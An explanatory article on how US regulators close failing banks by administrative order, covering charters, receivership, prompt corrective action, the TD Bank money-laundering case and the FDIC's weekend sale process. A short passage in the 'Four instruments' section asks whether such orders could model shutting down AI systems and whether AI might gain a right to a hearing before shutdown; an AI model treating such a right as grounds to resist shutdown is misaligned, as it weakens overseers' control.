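# Closing banks by administrative order, and whether it is a model for shutting down AI systems

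## What does it mean to close a bank by administrative order?

In the United States, a government official can close a bank by signing an order. The order is called administrative because it comes from a government agency rather than a court. No judge has to approve it first, and the bank has no right to a hearing before it takes effect. If the bank's owners think the agency was wrong, they can sue afterwards.

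In a recent and typical case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that charters and supervises national banks, closed United Fidelity Bank of Indiana on Friday, 27 November 2026. *Feds shut down $6B bank in largest financial shuttering in 3 years* (McGreevy, 2026) put the bank's assets at nearly $6 billion. Its failure will cost the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, an estimated $1.83 billion. *FDIC takes over failed United Fidelity Bank* (Williams, 2026) reported that another bank, First Citizens, took over most of the deposits, so much of the closed bank's business continued under another name. Knowing what a bank is in law and why it can fail so fast helps explain how.

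### A legal person that owes money on demand

A bank is a legal person like other companies, so it can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Unlike other companies, it needs a charter, the government grant that creates the bank and permits it to do business. Under *Title 12* of the U.S. Code, the founders of a national bank file articles of association and an organization certificate, and the bank then becomes a "body corporate" that can sue and be sued "as fully as natural persons". According to the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook* of February 2025, a firm without a charter cannot obtain federal deposit insurance or carry on the business of banking.

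The weak point of a bank is on its balance sheet. Take a very small one:

| What the bank owns | | What the bank owes, and what is left | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and other assets | 100 | Deposits | 90 |
| | | Equity (the owners' share) | 10 |

Depositors can ask for their 90 at any time, but the borrowers will repay the 100 over years, and the bank cannot hurry them. This usually causes no trouble, because only a few depositors want cash at once. If they all want it, the bank has to sell its loans quickly, to buyers who bid low because they have had no time to check them. If the sale brings 88, the loss of 12 wipes out the equity of 10 and leaves the depositors 2 short. The loans may still have been good, and the borrowers might have repaid all 100 if the bank had kept them.

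That shortfall gives each depositor a reason to hurry. If people collect their money in order of arrival, the first 88 of deposits are paid in full and the last 2 get nothing. If everyone shared the loss equally, each would get just under 98 cents on the dollar. Someone who merely suspects that others are about to withdraw therefore does better to go first, and if enough people act on that suspicion, the resulting run will bring the bank down. *A comparison of U.S. corporate and bank insolvency resolution* (Bliss and Kaufman, 2006) describes the same danger for any firm that relies on short-term credit. If creditors wrongly believe the firm is insolvent and withdraw their money, it has to sell assets at fire-sale prices, which can make it insolvent.

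Congress created the FDIC in 1933, after more than 9,000 financial institutions had suspended operations in four years. It generally insures deposits up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank and per type of account ownership. Fully insured depositors have little reason to join a bank run, but a company with several million dollars in one account still has plenty of reason to, because most of its money is uninsured.

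Insurance also changes who bears the loss. Suppose that 60 of the 90 in deposits are insured. The FDIC pays those depositors in full, takes over their claims, and shares the proceeds from the assets proportionally with the uninsured depositors. If the assets bring 88, then leaving expenses aside, the FDIC gets back about 58.7 and loses 1.3, while the uninsured depositors get 29.3 and lose 0.7. If officials had closed the bank while its assets would still bring 90, only the shareholders would have lost anything. This is much of the argument for letting officials act early, before a bank has missed a payment.

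### Why banks stay out of bankruptcy court

Most American companies that cannot pay their debts end up in a federal bankruptcy court. Bliss and Kaufman compare that process with the one for banks, and argue that almost every step of the bankruptcy process would go badly for a bank.

An ordinary bankruptcy case starts with a petition to a court. Creditors can file one only after the company has defaulted, while managers can file whenever they choose, sometimes for reasons of their own. In a bank run, the bank defaults only at the end, after the quickest depositors have withdrawn their money. Bank supervisors can act before then, whereas a court has to wait for creditors or managers to file.

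The next step is the stay, which stops creditors from collecting while the court decides who should get what. This helps a manufacturer because it keeps the factory in one piece. But a bank's main creditors are its depositors, who use their deposits as money. If a court froze the 90 in deposits from the example, households could not pay rent from their accounts and employers could not pay wages. Congress instead told the FDIC to pay insured deposits "as soon as possible".

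Closing a bank by administrative order is also faster than reorganizing a company under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code. In Chapter 11, the existing managers usually stay in charge, and for 120 days only they may propose a plan. Bliss and Kaufman note that courts have routinely extended this period. Creditors vote by class, and parties can appeal many decisions before they take effect. When a bank fails, the FDIC alone makes the decisions, and a creditor who objects can mostly just seek damages later.

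The U.S. Code's *Who may be a debtor* (2011) bars banks from bankruptcy altogether. The Senate report on the provision explains only that other laws already provide for liquidating banks. Carpenter and Contino (2023) discuss the policy behind those laws in *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures*, a study for the Congressional Research Service. They point first to the threat to public money, since the FDIC can borrow from the Treasury if its fund runs out. They also cite writers who stress the role of banks in everyday economic life, and others who stress the risk that insiders will loot a failing bank.

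The separate treatment is older than the modern bankruptcy code. In 1864 Congress let the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, "forthwith appoint a receiver" for a national bank that refused to redeem its own banknotes. The first permanent federal bankruptcy law, passed in 1898, excluded chartered banks.

None of this proves that the FDIC should have so much power. It runs the process while also being one of the largest creditors, which is strange by the standards of bankruptcy law. Since 1993, domestic depositors have ranked ahead of a bank's general creditors, and the FDIC takes the place of the insured depositors. General creditors therefore bear losses before the FDIC does, and Bliss and Kaufman worry that this may make officials slower to close banks and the FDIC less careful in selling the remaining assets. They favor a special regime provided that bank failures really do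 more damage to bystanders than other failures of the same size, and that the damage grows with the losses at the failed bank. Hynes and Walt (2010), in *Why Banks Are Not Allowed in Bankruptcy*, add that when an extremely large bank with complex debts fails, the FDIC may not be the party that gains or loses at the margin, which weakens the case for putting it in charge. They still conclude that it should keep control of most bank failures.

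### Who does what

In the United States, the OCC charters national banks and federal savings banks, and each state charters its own banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the state banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, along with the holding companies that own banks. The FDIC insures deposits and supervises the remaining state banks.

A bank is normally closed by the state or federal authority that chartered it, typically because the bank is insolvent, has too little capital or cannot meet withdrawals. In July 2026 the Kansas bank commissioner closed Small Business Bank of Lenexa, which had $73 million in assets and a single branch, and the FDIC (2026) announced that the branch would reopen the following Monday as part of Farmers State Bank. United Fidelity, about eighty times larger, was the seventh American bank to fail in 2026 and the biggest since 2024 (Duster,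 2026, *Federal regulators close United Fidelity in biggest U.S. bank closure since 2024*). Federal officials can also close a state-chartered bank when the state will not or cannot do it, but they rarely need to. In the crisis of 2008 to 2013, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve each did so once, according to the chapter *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships* in the FDIC's history of those years.

The FDIC nearly always becomes the bank's receiver, whoever signs the order. A receiver takes over a closed bank, sells or transfers its business, pays claims as far as the money goes, and winds the bank up. As receiver, the FDIC acquires the powers of the shareholders, directors and officers, and no other agency may direct it. The FDIC as receiver is legally separate from the FDIC as insurer, so the FDIC can hold a claim as insurer against a receivership it runs itself.

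A conservator has much the same powers as a receiver but uses them to preserve a troubled bank, ideally until it is sound again. The bank stays open and under its usual supervisors. Conservatorship is almost never used for banks. Neither the OCC nor any state authority has ever named the FDIC conservator of a bank, and the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress has since abolished, did so twice. Carpenter and Contino add that a conservatorship more often provides time to prepare a closure than it rescues a bank.

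Specialists use the word "resolution" when an authority handles a failed financial firm under special rules, outside ordinary bankruptcy. The FDIC sometimes uses it for only the first phase, the days in which it finds a buyer, and sometimes for the whole process through the last payment.

### The person, the business and the claims

When a bank closes, its business, its existence as a legal person and the claims against it can end years apart.

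The bank loses its business first. On closing day it loses the right to do anything new, and its deposits and some of its loans may pass immediately to a buyer. If no buyer is ready, the FDIC can move them to a bridge bank, a temporary bank that the FDIC controls until it finds a buyer. Customers may notice little change in either case.

A bank continues to exist as a legal person after its business closes. The classic authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1896 decision in *Chemical National Bank v. Hartford Deposit Company*. The Chemical National Bank of Chicago had rented an office for five years from 1 May 1893, and by 9 May it was insolvent. The receiver gave up the office at the end of July, the rooms stood empty until the following May, and the landlord sued the bank for those nine months' rent. The bank argued that the appointment of a receiver had in effect dissolved it, so no court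 could give judgment against it. The Court held that the bank had "ceased to be a going concern" but survived to pay its debts and distribute whatever remained, and it upheld the landlord's judgment for $9,000. Under Title 12, a national bank in receivership still exists until the receiver has "finally wound up" its affairs.

This seems to conflict with the FDIC's history of the 2008 crisis, in which the chartering authority revokes a bank's charter on the day of closure. The most likely explanation is that a charter both creates a legal person and permits it to do business, and that closure ends only the permission, leaving the legal person under the receiver's control. The distinction matters in practice because a bank that no longer existed could hardly challenge the receiver's appointment in court. Under another section of the U.S. Code, the Comptroller may appoint a receiver "without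 prior notice or hearings", and the bank then has 30 days to bring such a challenge.

Settling claims often takes the longest. Depositors need not file anything, but other creditors get at least 90 days to submit a claim, and the FDIC then has up to 180 days to accept or reject it. After that, creditors wait for the assets to sell, which can take many years. A receiver took over Citizens National Bank in May 2009, and the FDIC did not give notice that it would end the receivership until April 2026, almost 17 years later (FDIC, 2026). The receivership is also a legal entity and must itself be ended. The one for the First State Bank of Barboursville, West Virginia, "ceased to exist as a legal entity" on 1 February 2026, according to the FDIC's *Notice of Termination of Receiverships*.

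### Four instruments, and the question about AI

Four legal instruments matter here:

- Ending a national bank's charter takes away its permission to do business and, eventually, its existence as a legal person.
- Receivership puts a failed bank in the hands of the FDIC, which sells or transfers the business and pays the claims.
- Orderly liquidation authority, under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, lets the government place a failing financial company such as a bank's parent in FDIC receivership when ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability.
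- A resolution plan, or living will, is a document in which one of the largest financial companies sets out in advance how it could fail without serious disruption.

Some AI systems act faster than any official can decide, and the orders used to close banks may suggest a way to stop them. A trained AI model consists of its weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Shutdown means stopping an AI system but keeping the weights so that it can be restarted, while deletion means destroying every copy so that it can't be. AI systems currently have no legal personality. They hold no charter, own nothing and cannot sue, so an order to stop one has to go to the people or companies that run it or hold its weights. Officials closing a bank act first and allow review afterwards, but they usually have a weekend to do it, and it is unclear whether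 such a procedure could be quick enough for a system that acts in seconds. It is also unclear how the procedure would have to change if AI systems acquired legal rights, perhaps including a right to be heard before being switched off.

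## Who can close a bank, and how does that differ from revoking its charter?

Revoking a bank's charter and appointing a receiver are separate acts under the statutes, with separate grounds. The Comptroller can appoint a receiver for a national bank immediately, but has to win a lawsuit or hold a hearing before taking away its charter as a penalty. The FDIC's *Resolutions Handbook* (2019) and the FDIC's history of the 2008 crisis treat the two acts as parts of one event.

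### Taking the charter away

The oldest power dates from 1864 and is still in the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* title, at section 93(a). If the directors of a national bank knowingly violate the national banking laws, or knowingly let their staff do so, the bank forfeits all its "rights, privileges, and franchises". The franchise is the permission to do business that comes with the charter. The Comptroller cannot declare the forfeiture alone and has to sue the bank in federal court. Nobody can declare the bank dissolved until the court finds that the violation took place. Directors who took part or agreed are personally liable for the damage.

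Congress added a second power in 1992. FDIC board member Chopra, in *FDIC Enforcement Policy*, an undated discussion draft, traces it partly to the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, a global bank whose alleged customers included Saddam Hussein and the Medellín drug cartel. Bankers call the resulting provision, section 93(d), the "death penalty". It applies when a court convicts a national bank of certain crimes, and the crime determines how much choice the Comptroller has:

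- After a conviction for money laundering, or for knowingly dealing in criminal proceeds (sections 1956 and 1957 of title 18), the Comptroller must notify the bank that he or she intends to terminate its franchise, and must schedule a hearing.
- After a conviction for certain reporting offenses (sections 5322 and 5324 of title 31), the Comptroller may do the same but need not. These offenses include violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that makes banks report suspicious transactions and large cash deposits.

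Even in the first case, only the notice and the hearing are compulsory. The Comptroller must then weigh five factors before deciding whether to revoke the bank's charter: how far senior managers knew of the crime or took part in it, whether the bank had policies meant to prevent it, how fully the bank cooperated with investigators, what controls it has added since, and how much the local community would suffer from losing its services. Because of the last factor, a bank that has behaved badly can keep its charter if the community depends on it.

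The third route is to end the bank's deposit insurance. Under U.S. Code section 1818(a), the FDIC can do this if the bank has engaged in unsafe or unsound practices, is in an unsafe or unsound condition, or has violated a law, a regulation or a written agreement with the FDIC. The FDIC first tells the bank's main supervisor what is wrong and gives it at least 30 days to get the problem corrected, or less if the supervisor agrees. If the problem remains, the FDIC sends the bank a statement of charges and sets a hearing at least 30 days later, so the hearing usually comes at least two months after the supervisor is told. If the FDIC wins, existing deposits, minus any withdrawals, stay insured for another six months to two years.

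A bank that loses its deposit insurance still legally exists. But its chartering authority will probably close it, because all national banks and most state banks must have insurance, according to the FDIC's *Termination of Federal Deposit Insurance* (2022), a chapter of its enforcement manual. The chapter calls termination "a drastic remedy seldom applied" since 1991, and tells staff not to pursue it when the chartering authority expects to close the bank within about 90 days.

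The FDIC can act more quickly when a bank has no tangible capital left. Once the agency has begun termination proceedings, it can issue a temporary order suspending insurance on new deposits. The order takes effect no sooner than ten days after the bank receives it, and during those ten days the bank can ask a court to block it.

### Appointing a receiver

The Comptroller can act faster under section 191 of the U.S. Code, which allows the Comptroller to appoint a receiver without a hearing and defend the decision in court afterwards. The Comptroller needs only to determine that at least one ground for doing so exists. One ground, a board with fewer than five directors, applies only to national banks. The others come from section 1821(c)(5) of the U.S. Code, which covers all insured banks. Some of these depend on a number, some on an official's judgment, and some on whether an event happened.

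| Ground | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The bank's assets are less than its obligations | A number, though someone has to value the assets |
| The bank is "critically undercapitalized" | A number |
| The bank is undercapitalized, and lacks an acceptable recovery plan, fails to carry one out or has no reasonable prospect of recovering | A number, plus an event or a judgment |
| The bank is likely to be unable to pay its debts or meet withdrawals | Judgment about the future |
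| Actual or likely losses will use up nearly all its capital, with no reasonable prospect of recovery without federal help | Judgment about the future |
| The bank is in an unsafe or unsound condition | Judgment |
| Violations of law or unsafe practices have drained its assets, or are likely to weaken it or seriously harm depositors | Judgment |
| The bank willfully violates a final cease-and-desist order | An event |
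| The bank hides its records or refuses an inspection | An event |
| Its directors or shareholders consent | An event |
| It loses its deposit insurance | An event |
| A court finds it guilty of one of the money-laundering or reporting crimes described above | An event |

The grounds for closure that rest on judgment matter most in a run. The small bank in the earlier example had assets of 100 and equity of 10 when its depositors began to leave. It was solvent on paper, and its capital ratio would not have justified closing it that day. An official could still have closed it lawfully because it was likely to be unable to meet withdrawals. A bank's directors can also consent to a receivership, and they have less reason to resist because those who agree in good faith are not liable to shareholders or creditors for doing so.

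Until a 1991 law took effect, the Comptroller could appoint a receiver in three situations: a court had declared the bank's franchise forfeit, a creditor had gone unpaid for 30 days after winning a judgment, or the Comptroller had examined the bank and found it insolvent. Congress then removed forfeiture from the list, so appointing a receiver and revoking a charter are now separate powers. It also added grounds that let officials act before a bank becomes insolvent.

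Misconduct is among the modern grounds for closing a bank, but mostly in a restricted form. A violation of law counts if it has drained the bank's assets, or is likely to weaken the bank or harm its depositors or the insurance fund. Violating a cease-and-desist order counts only once the order is final, and by then the bank has had the chance of a hearing. A money-laundering conviction counts because a criminal court has already heard the case. The clearest exception is hiding the bank's books. Officials may close a bank for this without any earlier proceeding, presumably because they can't tell whether it is solvent without seeing them.

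Officials must generally hold a hearing before they punish a bank, but not before they close a failing one. This is sensible because a two-month delay makes little difference to a hearing about what directors did last year, whereas a bank run would be over long before two months of hearings ended. The distinction is imperfect, since "unsafe or unsound" conduct can support either a slow termination of insurance or, if it endangers the bank, an immediate receivership. Officials who believe that a bank's misconduct is ruining it can choose the faster route.

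### The 2 percent line and the 90-day clock

The grounds that rest on judgment let officials act early but do not require them to, so Congress added rules called prompt corrective action in the same 1991 law. These rules tighten as a bank's capital shrinks. Their stated purpose, in section 1831o of the U.S. Code, is to resolve banks' problems at the lowest possible long-term cost to the insurance fund.

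There are five capital categories. Banks in the top two, well capitalized and adequately capitalized, meet the minimum standards. A bank that falls below any of these minimums is undercapitalized and must generally submit a plan for restoring its capital within 45 days. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5 percent of the bank's assets. The bank generally may not grow until the supervisor accepts the plan, and it may not pay dividends that would leave it undercapitalized. If its capital falls further, the bank becomes significantly undercapitalized, and the supervisor must take at least one stronger measure, such as making it sell new shares, merge with another bank, shrink, or dismiss its managers.

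The last category is critically undercapitalized. Regulators set the threshold, but Congress barred them from setting it below tangible equity of 2 percent of total assets. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2024) uses that minimum. Tangible equity is roughly the owners' share of the bank, excluding items such as goodwill that nobody could sell to pay depositors.

The small bank shows where the line falls. Suppose all of its equity is tangible and it has to write off *x* of its loans. Its equity falls to 10 − *x* and its assets to 100 − *x*, so it reaches the line when

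(10 − *x*) / (100 − *x*) = 0.02

which gives *x* ≈ 8.2. At that point it has assets of about 91.8 against deposits of 90. It is still solvent, and if the remaining assets are worth what the books show, a receiver could repay every depositor and have something left over. That "if" is a large one. The ratio comes from the bank's accounts, and a bank in trouble may have been slow to admit its losses.

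Once a bank is critically undercapitalized, its supervisor has 90 days to appoint a receiver or, if the FDIC agrees, a conservator. The supervisor can take some other action instead, but only if the FDIC agrees and the supervisor has documented why this would better protect the insurance fund. That decision expires after another 90 days, and the supervisor must then either appoint a receiver or conservator or justify the delay again.

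If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it became so, the supervisor must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a bank that has positive net worth, is substantially following an approved capital plan, is profitable or shows a lasting improvement in earnings, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The head of the supervising agency and the chair of the FDIC must also both certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail.

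The 90-day limit applies to the officials and does not give the bank a grace period. Critical undercapitalization is itself a ground for receivership, so the supervisor can close the bank the day it crosses that threshold, or earlier on any of the other grounds.

Congress also created a check on slow supervisors. When a bank's failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the supervising agency's inspector general must generally review how the agency handled the bank and explain why the loss was so large. The fund's expected loss on United Fidelity is far above that. For smaller losses, the inspector general must still report which grounds officials used to appoint the receiver.

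### State banks, and the FDIC appointing itself

State officials usually close state-chartered banks and call in the FDIC, but Congress gave federal agencies three ways to step in if the state does not act.

The narrowest power lets the FDIC take over a bank by appointing itself after a state has acted. The state must have either closed the bank or put its own receiver or conservator in charge, and in the second case some depositor must have been unable to withdraw insured money for 15 consecutive days. The FDIC must also find, as Carpenter and Contino explain, that one of the federal grounds exists or existed.

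A state bank's federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, may also appoint the FDIC as receiver. The supervisor must first consult the state, and it may act only on the grounds that concern capital and only if the appointment is necessary for prompt corrective action. It may not delegate the decision.

The FDIC's board has the broadest power to close a bank. It may appoint the FDIC as receiver of any insured bank, including a national bank, on any ground in section 1821(c)(5). It must first consult the bank's federal supervisor and any state supervisor, but does not need their permission. It must also find that the appointment is necessary to reduce an expected loss to the insurance fund or the risk of one. A chartering authority therefore cannot keep a failing bank open at the FDIC's expense by declining to order it closed. The FDIC recommends this power to its staff as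 a much faster alternative to ending a bank's insurance.

### Has anyone used the "death penalty"?

In the autumn of 2024, American Banker's *The anti-money-laundering lever that regulators have never used* reported that no bank had lost its charter under the anti-money-laundering provision in the 32 years since Congress passed it.

Banks have avoided charter revocation in several ways. Riggs National Bank, which had held more than $10 million for the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, pleaded guilty to a Bank Secrecy Act crime in 2005. By the time the plea was final, another bank had agreed to buy it, and the statute protects a good-faith buyer from revocation. HSBC let drug cartels launder more than $881 million, but in 2012 it signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off as long as the company meets certain conditions. Without a conviction, HSBC did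 not face a revocation hearing. The parent company of U.S. Bank made a similar agreement in 2018.

TD Bank was a harder test of the provision because it did plead guilty. It was the tenth-largest bank in the United States when it and its American holding company entered their pleas on 10 October 2024, according to the Justice Department. For more than six years the bank had failed to monitor transactions worth about $18.3 trillion. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and five of its employees helped one of them. The Justice Department described the case as the first in which a national bank had pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money.

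In a letter to the Justice Department later that month, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) pointed out that the bank had pleaded guilty under the general conspiracy statute, section 371 of title 18. That statute isn't on the list of crimes that trigger a charter hearing. The holding company admitted causing the bank to break the reporting rules. Those crimes are on the list, but the list applies to banks and not to the companies that own them. So the Comptroller had no duty to schedule a hearing and no power to schedule one under section 93(d).

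Prosecutors had another conspiracy charge available, under subsection (h) of the money-laundering statute, section 1956. As worded, section 93(d) covers "any criminal offense" under section 1956, so a plea to that charge would have required a notice and a hearing. For individuals, the same offense has automatic consequences. In June 2026 the OCC (2026) wrote to a man convicted under subsection (h), in a matter concerning TD Bank, that he appeared to be barred from banking by operation of law, without any action by the OCC.

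Warren called the charges "absurd legal gymnastics" and argued that prosecutors had designed the settlement to keep the bank from losing its charter. The motive is her inference, but she was right that, under the statute, a money-laundering conviction would have forced the OCC to hold a hearing. Revocation would not have been automatic, because the Comptroller would still have had to weigh the five factors.

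The OCC had weak grounds for closing TD in other ways. To win a forfeiture suit under section 93(a), it would have had to prove that the directors knowingly violated the national banking laws, which do not include the money-laundering statutes. To appoint a receiver, it would have needed one of the grounds in the table. The closest was a violation of law likely to weaken the bank, but the OCC's findings concerned TD's compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act, not its ability to pay depositors.

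The OCC instead limited TD's growth. It brought a cease-and-desist case, in which a bank normally gets a hearing 30 to 60 days after the charges, and TD consented to the order (OCC's *Consent Order* (2024)). The bank paid the OCC a $450 million penalty, and the OCC capped its total assets at their level on 30 September 2024, which Legal Dive put at $434 billion. If TD misses its deadlines for fixing its controls, the OCC can make it cut its assets by up to 7 percent, or about $30 billion, and by up to another 7 percent for each further year it is late (OCC 2024). TD also needs the OCC's clearance to open branches, and its board must justify the bank's spending on the fixes before the bank pays a dividend.

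Michael Hsu, then the acting Comptroller, said that TD had put growth ahead of controls and that the cap would make it concentrate on building them. That explains the cap, but not why the bank was kept open. The best evidence on that question comes from Daniel Stipano, who spent 30 years at the OCC working on money-laundering rules. He told American Banker that a charter hearing would be very disruptive for any bank "of any consequence", and could damage the wider financial system if the bank were large enough. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement official, called the regulators' record "kind of outrageous" and blamed their fear of putting people out of work.

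Stipano's argument is strongest for a bank as large as TD, which is about seventy times the size of United Fidelity, and much weaker for a small bank whose deposits another bank could take over in a weekend. It also leaves the largest banks with the least to fear from the provision, which Congress is very unlikely to have intended in 1992.

Chopra proposed that if a bank's conviction related to money laundering but fell outside the listed crimes, the FDIC would start proceedings to end its deposit insurance under section 1818(a), where any violation of law is enough. The FDIC could consider the same step when prosecutors convicted only the holding company. His draft would have closed the gap that TD's plea exposed, but a bank in TD's position would still have received notice, a statement of charges and a hearing. If it lost, its existing deposits would have stayed insured for at least another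 six months.

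## How does the FDIC close a bank over a weekend?

The OCC closed United Fidelity on a Friday evening because the bank was "likely to be unable to pay its obligations", according to *United Fidelity Shut In Biggest Bank Failure in Years* (Percival, 2026). *United Fidelity Bank seized in biggest US bank failure since 2024* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the bank's 22 branches were due to reopen as First Citizens branches by Monday.

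A weekend is long enough only because the FDIC normally does most of the work beforehand. By the time an official signs the order, the FDIC has usually valued the bank's assets, shown its records to possible buyers, chosen one of them and signed a contract, leaving only the handover for the weekend.

### The weeks before

The process starts when a bank's chartering authority or main supervisor sends the FDIC a failing bank letter, warning that the bank is about to fail. *The Resolution Handbook at a Glance*, the FDIC's outline of lessons from the bank failures of the 1980s and early 1990s, gives 90 to 100 days for the whole process. The FDIC's 2025 handbook gives 90 days or less for a bank that is running out of capital, in line with the 90-day limit under prompt corrective action.

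The FDIC usually knows in advance that a bank may fail. *The FDIC's Resolution Planning Process* (2013), a review by the agency's inspector general, explains that the FDIC's supervisors give its resolution staff a list of banks likely to fail, and that the OCC and the Federal Reserve share similar information. The FDIC then assigns a team to the bank. Marketing specialists in Dallas look for buyers, while specialists in Washington compare the bids and prepare the case for the FDIC's board. Others copy the deposit and loan records from the bank's computers.

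Members of the team visit the bank and ask its directors to let approved bidders inspect it. The FDIC limits how many people know about the planned closing, since the news could easily start a run.

The FDIC typically hires outside specialists to value the bank. They sort the loans and other assets by type, examine a sample of each type and apply the results to the rest. They estimate both what the FDIC would get by selling the assets now and what it could collect by holding them to maturity.

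Most bidders are healthy banks. The FDIC chooses whom to invite based on size, capital, location and supervisory ratings, and checks with each bank's regulators before approaching it. If the failing bank is minority-owned, other minority-owned banks get a two-week head start when time allows. Bidders sign a confidentiality agreement before entering a virtual data room, a secure website that holds the failing bank's financial records and the draft contracts. All bidders see the same information, which excludes customers' personal details.

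Bidders then submit sealed bids, ideally one or two weeks before the closing. A bid normally contains a price for the bank's assets and a premium for its deposits. Deposits are debts, but bidders will pay for them because they bring customers and are often a cheap source of funds. A bidder can offer to take all the deposits or only the insured ones.

The bank can still avoid closure during these weeks by raising capital or finding its own buyer. If it does, the FDIC stops the process. According to the FDIC's history of the 2008 crisis, nothing is final until the day of closure, and fraud or a shortage of cash sometimes forces officials to close a bank with very little preparation. A bank run therefore makes closure more urgent while leaving officials less time to prepare for it.

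### Sale, payoff or bridge bank

The FDIC has three basic ways to deal with a failed bank. It can sell the business, pay the insured depositors and liquidate the assets, or run the business itself until it finds a buyer.

The usual method is a purchase and assumption, in which a healthy bank purchases some or all of the failed bank's assets and assumes some or all of its deposits. Because the deposits are usually worth more than the assets that come with them, the FDIC makes up the difference in cash:

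cash from the FDIC = deposits assumed − price of assets bought − premium

If a buyer assumes deposits of 900, buys assets for 300 and pays a premium of 10, the FDIC pays it the remaining 590. In this basic version, the buyer takes mainly cash and securities, and the FDIC keeps the loans to sell later. In a whole-bank version, the buyer takes nearly everything, at a discount. First Citizens' purchase of United Fidelity was close to a whole-bank deal. According to Percival, First Citizens got a $2.6 billion discount on the assets and left behind only certain brokered deposits, which customers place through an intermediary.

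When the loans are hard to value, the FDIC can agree to share future losses on them with the buyer. The older FDIC handbook gives a typical split of 80 percent for the FDIC and 20 percent for the buyer. Loss sharing attracts bidders who would otherwise stay away, but both sides must administer the agreement for years.

The FDIC falls back on a deposit payoff when there are no bids, when no bid costs less than liquidation, or when there is no time to arrange a sale. It pays depositors up to the insurance limit, generally on the next business day, and then liquidates the bank. It can also pay another local bank to handle the insured accounts, or set up a temporary bank with limited powers to give people time to move their money. It has closed most of these temporary banks within 30 to 45 days.

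A bridge bank gives the FDIC more time to sell a failed bank. It suits a large or complex bank whose business is worth preserving but which the FDIC could not sell in time. The OCC charters the new bank, and the FDIC moves the failed bank's deposits and selected assets into it, replaces the directors and removes any executives who contributed to the failure. The bridge bank can operate for two years, with up to three one-year extensions.

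FDIC officials prefer to avoid bridge banks. In October 2025 Travis Hill, then the agency's acting chair, called them typically undesirable and said the 2023 failures had shown how costly and difficult they could be, according to Orrick InfoBytes' *FDIC’s Hill highlights lessons from large bank failures and resolution planning reforms* (2025). He generally preferred to sell a failed bank over the weekend. One likely reason is that customers and skilled employees have a strong incentive to leave a bank whose owner is trying to get rid of it.

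### The least-cost test

A 1991 law requires the FDIC to close a failed bank by the method that costs the insurance fund least.

Suppose a failed bank has deposits of 900, of which 800 are insured, and no other debts. Liquidating its assets would bring 750. In a payoff, the FDIC pays the insured depositors 800 and then shares the 750 proportionally with the uninsured ones:

cost of payoff = 800 − 750 × (800 / 900) ≈ 133

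The uninsured depositors get about 83 of their 100 and lose 17.

Now suppose a bidder offers to take all the deposits and all the assets if the FDIC pays it 120. This costs the FDIC less than a payoff, and the uninsured depositors lose nothing. The bidder takes on debts of 900 and gets 120 in cash, so it must think the assets and customers together are worth at least 780, which is 30 more than liquidation would bring. It may expect to keep many of the customers and to collect more from borrowers than a quick sale would raise.

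A rival bidder wants only the 800 of insured deposits and will pay a premium of 20 for them. The FDIC keeps the assets and liquidates them for 750. The premium brings the total to be shared to 770. The FDIC gets 684 of that, so its cost is about 116.

| Option | Cost to the FDIC | Loss to uninsured depositors | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 133 | 17 | 150 |
| Buyer takes all deposits and assets for a payment of 120 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
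| Buyer takes insured deposits for a premium of 20 | 116 | 14 | 130 |

The FDIC has to choose the rival's bid, although it leaves depositors and the FDIC together worse off, because the test counts only the cost to the insurance fund. The FDIC's 2025 handbook explains that a bid for all the deposits has to be good enough to cover what the uninsured depositors would otherwise lose. The law makes an exception when a failure threatens the wider financial system, and officials used it for Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

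The example is simplified. The FDIC also has to subtract the receivership's expenses, allow for lawsuits the bank may lose, and convert future payments to present values, since money from a loan sold in three years is worth less than the same amount today. Lenders with collateral are paid before depositors, up to the value of that collateral, which reduces what the FDIC can recover.

In practice, the 750 that the example takes as known would be an estimate based on a sample of loans. If the specialists had estimated liquidation proceeds above 765, only 2 percent higher, a payoff would have looked cheaper than the offer to take everything for 120. The test specifies which costs count, but close decisions depend on valuations that nobody can check until the assets are sold.

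### Friday evening to Monday morning

After the FDIC's board or its delegate approves the winning bid, the buyer signs the contract. Officials usually wait for the branches to close on Friday before serving the order.

Then, in quick succession, the bank loses its permission to do business, the FDIC becomes its receiver, and everything the bank owns and owes goes into the receivership. The FDIC immediately transfers to the buyer whatever the buyer has agreed to take.

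The practical work takes longer. FDIC staff take control of the premises and records, post notices on the doors and online, and notify the other banks that the failed bank does business with. With help from the bank's employees, they enter unrecorded transactions and make sure every account balances. They then split the accounts into two sets of books, one for the buyer and one for the receivership. They also have to arrange for incoming wages and cash machine withdrawals, because customers keep using their accounts in the meantime.

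If the FDIC sells only the insured deposits, staff also have to work out how much of each depositor's money is insured. The insurance limit applies per depositor, not per account, so they must first add up each person's accounts of the same ownership type.

The FDIC can do all this in a weekend partly because it has had a lot of practice. Between 2008 and 2012 it dealt with 465 failed banks, with total assets of more than $674 billion, according to its Office of Inspector General (OIG). Staff follow a closing manual, another manual for balancing the books, and a plan that lists the risks specific to that bank. The OIG judged the controls on this planning adequate, but did not assess the design or performance of the controls used after closing.

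If the FDIC has found a buyer, the branches open on Monday under the buyer's name and the depositors become its customers. The buyer and the FDIC may spend up to another 364 days correcting balances and settling what each owes the other. The buyer can usually make the FDIC take back any loan that turns out to be based on forged or stolen documents.

### The receiver's powers

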